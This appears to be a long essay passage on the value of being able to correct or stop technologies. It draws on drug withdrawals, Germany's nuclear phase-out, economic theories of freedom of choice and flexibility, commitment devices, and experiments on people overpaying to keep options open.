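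Withdrawing a drug can take years even when the regulator has reserved the power to do so. The FDA reserved that power in 2011 when it approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A trial of about 1,700 women, published in 2019, found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal the following year, but the manufacturer contested the decision, and the approval did not end until April 2023, more than three years after the trial was published.

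In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The figures published in 2025 and 2026 do not show whether these changes have worked, because all the drugs that Naci and colleagues studied were approved before the reform. Past withdrawals took five years on average, so it is too soon to judge the drugs approved since.

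### Closing Germany's reactors

People who can stop a technology quickly can also stop it by mistake. Germany had 17 nuclear reactors in March 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. An earlier government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. Almost immediately after the accident, her government took eight older reactors offline, and by May it had decided to close those for good and the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

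Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, put the cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution. According to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then compared what happened with what the model predicted would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. Coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after they allowed for faster investment in renewables.

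The result depends a good deal on the data and method. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2020 working paper of the same title used data up to 2017 and estimated a cost of $12 billion a year. No one can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, and the longer the period, the harder it is to say what investors and governments would have done. For example, older reactors might have needed expensive repairs, or the closures might have strengthened political support for wind and solar power.

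A more basic objection is that the €3 billion to €8 billion figure leaves out the benefits of closing reactors, which are a lower risk of an accident and less new waste. Deschenes admits these benefits are hard to measure. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. The world has had two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten reactors Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster each year. Leaving waste aside, closing them would have been worth €3 billion a year only if a disaster cost about €3 trillion. The Japanese government's estimates for Fukushima are below €200 billion.

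Hansen and Tickner argued that warnings about nuclear power were not a false alarm, because critics were also worried about its waste and high cost. These are reasonable grounds for not building a reactor, but weaker grounds for closing one early, when its owners have already paid for it and much of its waste exists.

The deaths came from burning coal, so Germany could have avoided many of them by closing coal plants first. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of residents supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people notice a nuclear accident more readily than deaths from air pollution, which are hard to trace to any one power station. Some residents may also have understood the harm and still thought the phase-out worthwhile.

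The German case shows that the downsides of shutting down a technology include the harm done by whatever replaces it. An engineer can tell from inspecting a reactor how quickly it can be switched off, but not whether coal or wind will take its place.

### Which harms are easier to foresee?

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson explains why societies have handled some technological risks much better than others. He considers what people know about a risk and how much power they have to act on it.

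Harms are easiest to predict when a new technology causes them in a familiar way. Engineers can predict the fumes from a new kind of engine if they know what it burns because, as Parson remarks, even disruptive innovation does not change the chemical elements. He thinks most successes in environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s have involved harms of this kind, though regulation usually came after the pollution. The predictability of these harms contradicts the strongest version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody can know anything useful about a technology's harms while it is new.

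It also improves on his example of the car. Someone in 1908 who knew about coal smoke could have guessed that exhaust fumes would be unpleasant and perhaps unhealthy. But nobody could have predicted the smog that forms when sunlight acts on those fumes, because scientists did not discover that process until the 1950s.

Parson finds two other groups of risks that societies have managed fairly well despite knowing less about them. The first is rare disasters in complex systems such as nuclear power and aviation, where a few expert organisations can build in several layers of protection. He compares the roughly 4,000 deaths projected from Chernobyl with the 13,200 attributed to American coal plants in 2010 alone. The second is dangers from scientific research, such as early experiments in combining DNA, which governments can control through funding. He admits that luck might partly explain the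 absence of a catastrophe in either group, since a few decades may be too short to judge very rare events.

Prediction is much harder when the way a technology causes harm is new. Refrigerants containing chlorine seemed safe for decades, until chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer. Prediction is also hard when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with smartphones and dangerous driving. It is hard too for broad, loosely defined fields such as synthetic biology or artificial intelligence, where one name covers many capabilities with different risks. Parson expects these harder cases to become more common.

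Some of the harm from asbestos was predictable and some was not. Inspectors knew in 1898 that dust could injure the lungs, so the lung scarring was predictable, and the delay in preventing it was a failure to control the dust. The link between asbestos and mesothelioma was new. Familiar mechanisms can also mislead. Saccharin caused cancer in rats, and regulators reasonably assumed it might do so in people, but they were wrong.

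For the harder risks, Parson recommends acting earlier and accepting that some controls will be too strict. Regulators would know less when they imposed these controls, so they would need to be able to tighten or loosen them later. He would give technical agencies more authority to make such changes, and concedes that this raises problems of accountability.

### What this means for the cost-benefit test

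The formula for the break-even probability uses the share of harms that a warning catches, $h$, and the share of harmless cases in which it sounds, $f$. The histories of asbestos and Makena suggest that $h$ should count only the harms that someone then stops in time. In the original example, correctability was worth 9 when harm was 10 per cent likely. If the authorities ignored half of all warnings, true and false alike, they would also avoid half of the needless shutdowns, and correctability would be worth 4.5. If they ignored half of the true warnings but acted on all the false ones, it would be worth 1.8, the same as when the monitors caught half as many harms.

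In practice, true warnings probably face longer delays than false ones. A company has good reason to hurry research that will clear a safe product, but it gains from prolonging doubt about a harmful one. The slow confirmation of weaker cancer drugs fits this pattern, as does the attempt by the directors of Turner Brothers, the British asbestos firm, to suppress Doll's findings about their workers.

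The German closures are also relevant to $G$, the loss from a mistaken shutdown, which was 120 in the example. If the replacement did another 120 of damage, $G$ would double and correctability would be worth 3.6 instead of 9. A regulator who expects harmful replacements should therefore demand stronger evidence before stopping a technology.

Developers may be able to estimate $h$ and $f$ for familiar kinds of harm, but when the mechanism is unknown, monitors may do no better than chance until somebody discovers it. The ability to stop can still be useful if it lasts long enough. More than forty years after manufacturers introduced CFC refrigerants, chemists discovered that they threatened the ozone layer, yet governments still agreed to restrict them in 1987, and substitutes were available.

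None of these records gives general values for $h$ and $f$. Accelerated approval comes closest, because the FDA lists every drug it approves this way, including those that never caused controversy. But the list shows only how many drugs have passed their trials, not how many work. Like any track record, these also omit the harms that nobody noticed, which makes detection look better than it is.

Parson's classification does not solve this problem, because he sorted most of his cases after their harms had become known, and a developer may not be able to tell beforehand which kind a new technology belongs to. An inspector in 1898 would have classed asbestos with the other harmful dusts and correctly expected scarring, but would not have foreseen mesothelioma.

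## Is flexibility valuable in itself?

Calculating what correctability is worth always requires estimating the losses it prevents. If flexibility were also valuable in itself, a society could justify paying for it without predicting any harm, and Croy's main argument would be much weaker.

Collingridge often wrote as if more options were always better, and he called time a "powerful closer of options". But as Croy objected, the number of options is always practically infinite, and every decision opens some and closes others. A country that builds a motorway can no longer farm the land under it, but it can now build warehouses and suburbs alongside. If only desirable options matter, people can easily tell afterwards which decisions left them with some, but telling beforehand requires prediction.

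### Counting options

Economists have studied a formal version of this problem. They call the collection of things a person can choose from an opportunity set, or a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank menus by how much freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three conditions that any ranking should meet:

- Two menus with one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
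- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Although these conditions sound harmless, the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called "naive". For example, a menu of trams and buses must rank equal to a menu of cars and bicycles. Trams alone offer as much freedom as cars alone, so adding buses to both makes trams and buses equal to cars and buses. Buses alone offer as much freedom as bicycles alone, so adding cars to both makes cars and buses equal to cars and bicycles. The same steps work for longer menus, and the second condition puts a longer menu above a shorter one.

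The economist Amartya Sen objected that the quality of the options matters too. Three options a person considers dreadful do not give the same freedom as three the person considers excellent. He also rejected the first condition, because someone who has to hop home on one leg is less free than someone who has to walk, though neither has a choice.

The third condition causes trouble when options are alike. A country with one type of reactor gains little variety from a second, nearly identical type and much more from a wind farm, but either addition raises the number of options by one. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposes comparing the range of the options as well as their number. This suits an energy planner better, because one fault can shut down many similar reactors at once, as corrosion did in France in 2022.

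Measuring flexibility by the range of options accounts for how similar the options are, but not how good they are. Sen's objection is essentially the same as Croy's, and it means a planner has to know which options will turn out to be good.

### Freedom under ignorance

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek based the case for freedom largely on ignorance. Nobody knows in advance who will discover something useful or which freedoms that person will need. A government that allowed only the freedoms whose benefits it could foresee would therefore lose all the unforeseen benefits.

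The political philosopher Ian Carter made a related argument in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) and explained it again in an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter and Costella, 2021). A specific freedom, such as the freedom to practise a religion, has value because of what it lets people do. Carter thinks that freedom also has "non-specific" value, which does not depend on the value of the particular things a person is free to do. He concludes that people have reason to care how much freedom they have overall, and that they should measure it without first judging which actions are worthwhile.

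Carter also answers Croy's point about infinity. He would add up the combinations of actions that nobody prevents a person from performing, taking account of their physical extent, rather than simply count them. Two fields can each contain infinitely many points and still differ in size. Carter and Costella discuss an objection by the economist Robert Sugden, who agrees that freedom has something like non-specific value but denies that anyone can measure it neutrally, because every way of dividing up actions reflects somebody's values. Carter accepts that this might be true but thinks his measure can still work. Applying it to technology would be a serious practical difficulty, though, because it is hard to see how an official could work out whether a country has more freedom with five kinds of power station or with three kinds and a better railway.

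Something can have non-specific value and still be valuable only as a means. For example, someone moving to an unfamiliar country would be wise to take cash, even without knowing what they will want to buy. Hayek's argument for liberty seems to be of this kind, since he acknowledged that there would be little case for liberty if people knew everything, including their own future wishes.

Taking the cash also depends on a modest prediction that the country will have things worth buying. Hayek similarly relied on past experience, in which free people often discovered useful things no planner expected. This is a track record, like the record of large engineering projects, and it gives Croy some of the predictive accuracy he asked for. But a developer can't use it to determine whether a particular option is worth $10 million.

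### Preparing for a change of taste

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how an economist can explain a liking for larger menus without assuming that anyone values choice for its own sake. He considered people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. They never consider a menu worse than a smaller one contained in it, and they may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such people behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. If $s$ stands for a possible future taste, $\pi(s)$ for its probability and $u(x,s)$ for how much someone with that taste would value option $x$, then the value of a menu $A$ is

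$$V(A)=\sum_s \pi(s)\,\max_{x\in A}u(x,s)$$

Suppose a town can reserve land for a tramway, a busway or both, and will build one of them in ten years. If residents prefer trams by then, a tramway will be worth 10 and a busway 4. If they prefer buses, the values will be reversed. If the two preferences are equally likely, reserving land for only one scheme is worth 7 on average. Reserving land for both is worth 10, because the town can build whichever the residents want, so the town should pay up to 3 for the second reservation. If everyone knew that the residents would prefer trams, the second reservation would be worth nothing.

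The preference that Pattanaik and Xu derived also fits this formula. Suppose a person will want exactly one of ten options, considers each equally likely to be the one they want, and has no use for the others. A menu of three then has a 30 per cent chance of containing the right option, and a menu of six has a 60 per cent chance. This person ranks menus by the number of options they contain, just like someone who values every extra option in itself.

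An economist who observes only people's choices therefore cannot tell whether they value flexibility as an end or as a means. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon relaxed one of Kreps's conditions and showed that anyone who never thinks that adding options makes a menu worse can be described as extremely pessimistic about their own future tastes. This makes the difficulty worse, because a description that fits everyone with this preference can hardly prove that uncertainty is their real reason for valuing flexibility.

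Nehring (1999) extended Kreps's approach in a way that suits Collingridge better, by interpreting uncertainty about future preferences as a sign that people expect contingencies they cannot foresee. It is reasonable to want flexibility for that reason. But these methods start from what people prefer and infer the weights that would explain it, so the town cannot use them to find out how much it ought to pay for the second reservation.

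### Would flexibility matter if people knew everything?

We can test whether flexibility is valuable in itself by considering a case without uncertainty. *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value* (Pellegrino, 2014) describes two contented Communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where Communism is the only option, and Rose lives in New York, where she could join any party. Both do exactly what they want. Many people would still say that Rose has the better life, and since the two have achieved the same thing, the reason seems to be her freedom.

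Pellegrino nevertheless thinks freedom has no value of its own. If every extra option added value, a large enough set of worthless options would be better than a small set containing something worthwhile. He calls this the "liberal repugnant conclusion". In his view, freedom is a condition that allows other things to have their full value, so Rose's political activity is worth more because she chose it.

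This objection refutes the view that freedom is the only thing of value, or that its value grows without limit. Carter needs neither claim, since he accepts that the value of particular options matters too. Someone could hold that having more options improves a life a little, and that each additional option adds less. That would explain the preference for Rose's life without implying that a thousand useless options are better than one good one.

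Even if Carter is right, his argument is about people's freedom, and a correctable technology does not always make people freer. A national electricity grid is expensive to remove, but it lets millions of people do things they otherwise could not. The car gave drivers a lot of freedom but took some from children who had played in the street. A utility that owns ten small power stations instead of one large one has more options, but it is not a person whose life could be better for having them, and its customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong. The intrinsic value of freedom is therefore at most a weak reason to pay for flexible machinery, though it is a stronger one where a technology directly limits how people can live.

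### Accountability now

Genus and Stirling argue for flexibility on political grounds, without relying on its intrinsic value or on forecasts. They think that people who develop technologies should answer for how they make decisions today, and they draw from Collingridge a list of qualities to look for, including openness, inclusion, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. The public can check for these immediately. It would take twenty years to test a minister's promise that a reactor programme will be safe and cheap, but a parliamentary committee can find out this month whether the ministry considered alternatives, consulted the people affected and negotiated a way out of the contract.

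In a democracy, people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can hope to overturn it later, even if the decision turns out to be harmless. This seems to be the best case for valuing flexibility apart from the damage it prevents, although flexibility is still a means here, to fair government.

Genus and Stirling acknowledge that the qualities on the list can conflict. An open and inclusive public debate might end with a large majority in favour of an irreversible dam. Collingridge also wanted the interest groups involved in a decision to share power, each with a veto. Vetoes would prevent many hasty commitments but could also prevent corrections. If asbestos manufacturers had held a veto over dust limits, British workers would probably have waited even longer for protection.

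The argument also doesn't settle how much to pay for flexibility. A committee can establish that a contract has an exit clause, but whether the clause was worth an extra $50 million depends on how likely the government is to use it and how much it values the public's ability to change its mind. Voters can decide how much that ability is worth without a forecast, but they need one to judge how likely the government is to use the clause.

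### Leaving later generations a choice

Future people have no vote on decisions that will affect them, which is one reason France requires its nuclear waste repository to be reversible. Thomas Jefferson took a more radical view in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated that laws and public debts should therefore lapse after 19 years.

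Valuing flexibility for its own sake is attractive because it doesn't require us to guess what later generations will want or what they will count as a harm. But options also come with duties, since the people who inherit an open repository must pay to look after it whether or not they want the choice. Once it closes, their descendants will have little more practical choice than they would have had without any legal provision for reversibility.

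Madison replied to Jefferson that some debts pay for things that benefit posterity. Irreversible projects can benefit posterity too. Londoners inherited Victorian sewers that they never chose and could hardly replace, but few would prefer to have inherited no sewers and the freedom to decide what to build. Money spent on keeping one option open also cannot go towards schools or research, which would give later generations other options. Fairness to those generations is a good reason to keep important choices open when doing so is cheap, but when it is expensive, somebody has to judge whether they would find those choices more useful than what they would inherit instead.

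### When it pays to give up an option

In Kreps's model, an extra option never does harm, because a person can ignore it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, showed that an extra option often does harm when other people are watching. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

Regulators can face a similar problem. Suppose a ministry orders factories to fit filters within five years, at a total cost of $10 million. If the factories are not ready by then, enforcing the rule will close them and cost the country $50 million, while postponing it will allow another $30 million of pollution damage. A ministry that is free to postpone will do so. The owners expect this and don't buy the filters. If the law forbids postponement, they buy the filters to avoid closure. Removing the ministry's option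 to postpone therefore saves the country $20 million.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied people who bind themselves against their own future weakness. His best-known example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Ulysses knew what was coming, because Circe had warned him about the Sirens and told him how to get past them. He also arranged for his crew to release him, which they did once the danger was over.

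Commitment therefore depends on prediction at least as much as flexibility does. The law against postponement works well if filters are the right remedy, and badly if they give off something worse than the smoke. When people know very little about a technology, they have less reason to commit themselves, except to looking for mistakes. For example, the FDA can require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug, which prevents the company from putting off the search for evidence.

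Elster later stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others more than themselves. This complicates the comparison with Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. A government that signs a sixty-year contract for a power station mostly binds its successors.

### Reforms and investments that need to last

Making every decision easy to reverse makes the good ones easy to reverse too. Suppose a parliament protects a forest by an ordinary law, and each later parliament has a 5 per cent chance of repealing it and letting developers clear the land. A single repeal is enough to lose the forest, so its chance of surviving twenty parliaments is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent.

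The sensible reply is that keeping the forest's future open requires a law that is somewhat hard to change. Requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal makes the protection harder to remove, but it preserves the more important choice between having a forest and not having one. This argument works when one side of a decision is much harder to undo than the other. It helps less with a reform such as a new school curriculum, which is about as easy to abandon as to restore. Reformers who want to make such a policy permanent have to explain why they are less likely to be mistaken than their successors.

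Investors have a different complaint, that changeable rules make long-term projects riskier. Madison warned Jefferson that laws which kept expiring would unsettle property and discourage steady work. A company that borrows $1 billion to build a plant that will last 30 years needs to earn about $65 million a year to repay the loan at 5 per cent interest. If lenders demand 8 per cent because they fear the government will change the rules, the company needs about $89 million a year. The extra $24 million is part of the price of correctability, and the company pays it even if the rules never change.

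Governments can reduce this cost by making rule changes predictable. They can publish review dates and the evidence that would lead them to act, as the planners of London's flood defences did. They can also promise compensation. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion over its decision to close their reactors early. But compensation raises the remedy cost, so a government that promises generous payments may later be reluctant to correct its mistakes. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as opposing subsidies and tax allowances that prop up a favoured technology, which would rule out another common way of reassuring investors. Smaller and shorter-lived plants ease the conflict, since their owners recover their money before the rules have much time to change.

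### Urgent problems

As Croy argued, delay can cost more than flexibility saves. For example, if waiting a year for a flexible design costs $50 million, and flexibility would save $300 million if something went wrong, the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of trouble is above one in six.

The moon race, one of Croy's examples, supports this argument. To save time, NASA tested the Saturn V rocket with all its stages working from the first flight, instead of adding them one by one. It could take that risk partly because everyone agreed on the goal and would know at once whether the rocket had worked. Few of the technologies that worried Collingridge give such clear results.

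The search for a cure for AIDS, another of his examples, supports the opposite conclusion. Pressure from patients led the FDA to adopt accelerated approval, so urgency led regulators to choose a more correctable procedure.

Some urgent projects have also kept several options open by spending more. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, pursued several ways of producing bomb material at the same time. In 1944 its scientists found that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, so they switched to a more difficult design that a small group had already been studying. A project with less money would have had to choose one approach.

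Climate change is a harder case for Collingridge's incrementalism, because responding to it may require very large investments that last for decades. Solar panels and wind turbines have eased the problem, since factories can produce them quickly and in great numbers, but a grid that relies on them still needs long transmission lines, which have most of the features Collingridge warned about.

### Paying too much to keep doors open

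People may also want to keep options open when doing so is plainly not worth it. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this with a computer game in which players had three doors, each leading to a room, and a fixed number of clicks, usually 100. Each click inside a room earned a few cents, but moving to another room used a click and earned nothing. All the doors stayed available for some players, while for others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 clicks without a visit. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

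| Experiment | Players | Average moves, doors always available | Average moves, doors that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 157 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Practice round; some players also pay 3¢ per move | 86 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Rooms with different average payoffs | 91, including those who could restore doors | 6.1 | 12.8 |

In the basic game, all three rooms paid 3¢ a click on average, so the best strategy was to stay in one room. Players with permanent doors gave up 8 per cent of the possible earnings by moving around, and players with vanishing doors gave up 14 per cent. The players did not know that the rooms were equally good, so some exploring was reasonable.

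Another experiment, with 105 players and 50 clicks each, tested whether ignorance of the payoffs was the explanation. Some players practised first, and others learned that the three averages were identical and saw graphs of the payoffs. Both groups moved less than players who had neither practice nor this information, but the threat of losing a door had about as much effect as before. Players facing that threat were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, which used three clicks and taught them very little.

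Charging for each move reduced switching only slightly. Shin and Ariely say the 3¢ fee doubled the cost of a move, but a move already used up a click, and clicks in that experiment earned 10¢ on average. The fee therefore seems to have raised the cost by only 30 per cent, which makes their evidence that players ignored the price weaker than they suggest.

The last experiment separated a desire for flexibility from a dislike of loss. Some players could restore a vanished door at any time, either for free or for a fee of 6¢ or 30¢. Players who could restore doors for free lost no options when a door vanished, yet they still moved 10.4 times on average. That was much closer to the 12.8 moves of players who lost doors permanently than to the 6.1 of players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear.

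Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, replicated the basic effect with 63 German students but interpreted it more charitably. They replaced the rooms with slot machines in three imaginary casinos. Students heard that the machines paid less with use in one casino, paid more with use in another, and stayed the same in the third. In fact, none of the machines changed. In the stable casino, the threat of losing a machine raised the average number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9, and the increase was largest where students expected payouts to fall. Keeping alternatives available makes sense if the current option is likely to get worse. Neth and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people were readier to abandon poor options when the differences between them were easier to see.

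These experiments are a good reason to distrust a strong feeling that an option must be saved, and to ask who would use it and what they would gain. They are weaker evidence that societies spend too much on correctability. The players spent their own money to keep options for themselves, whereas a developer who pays for a correctable design is often protecting other people. The players also saw each door shrink on the screen. When a technology becomes entrenched, its alternatives usually disappear without a visible warning, so people may pay too little to keep them.
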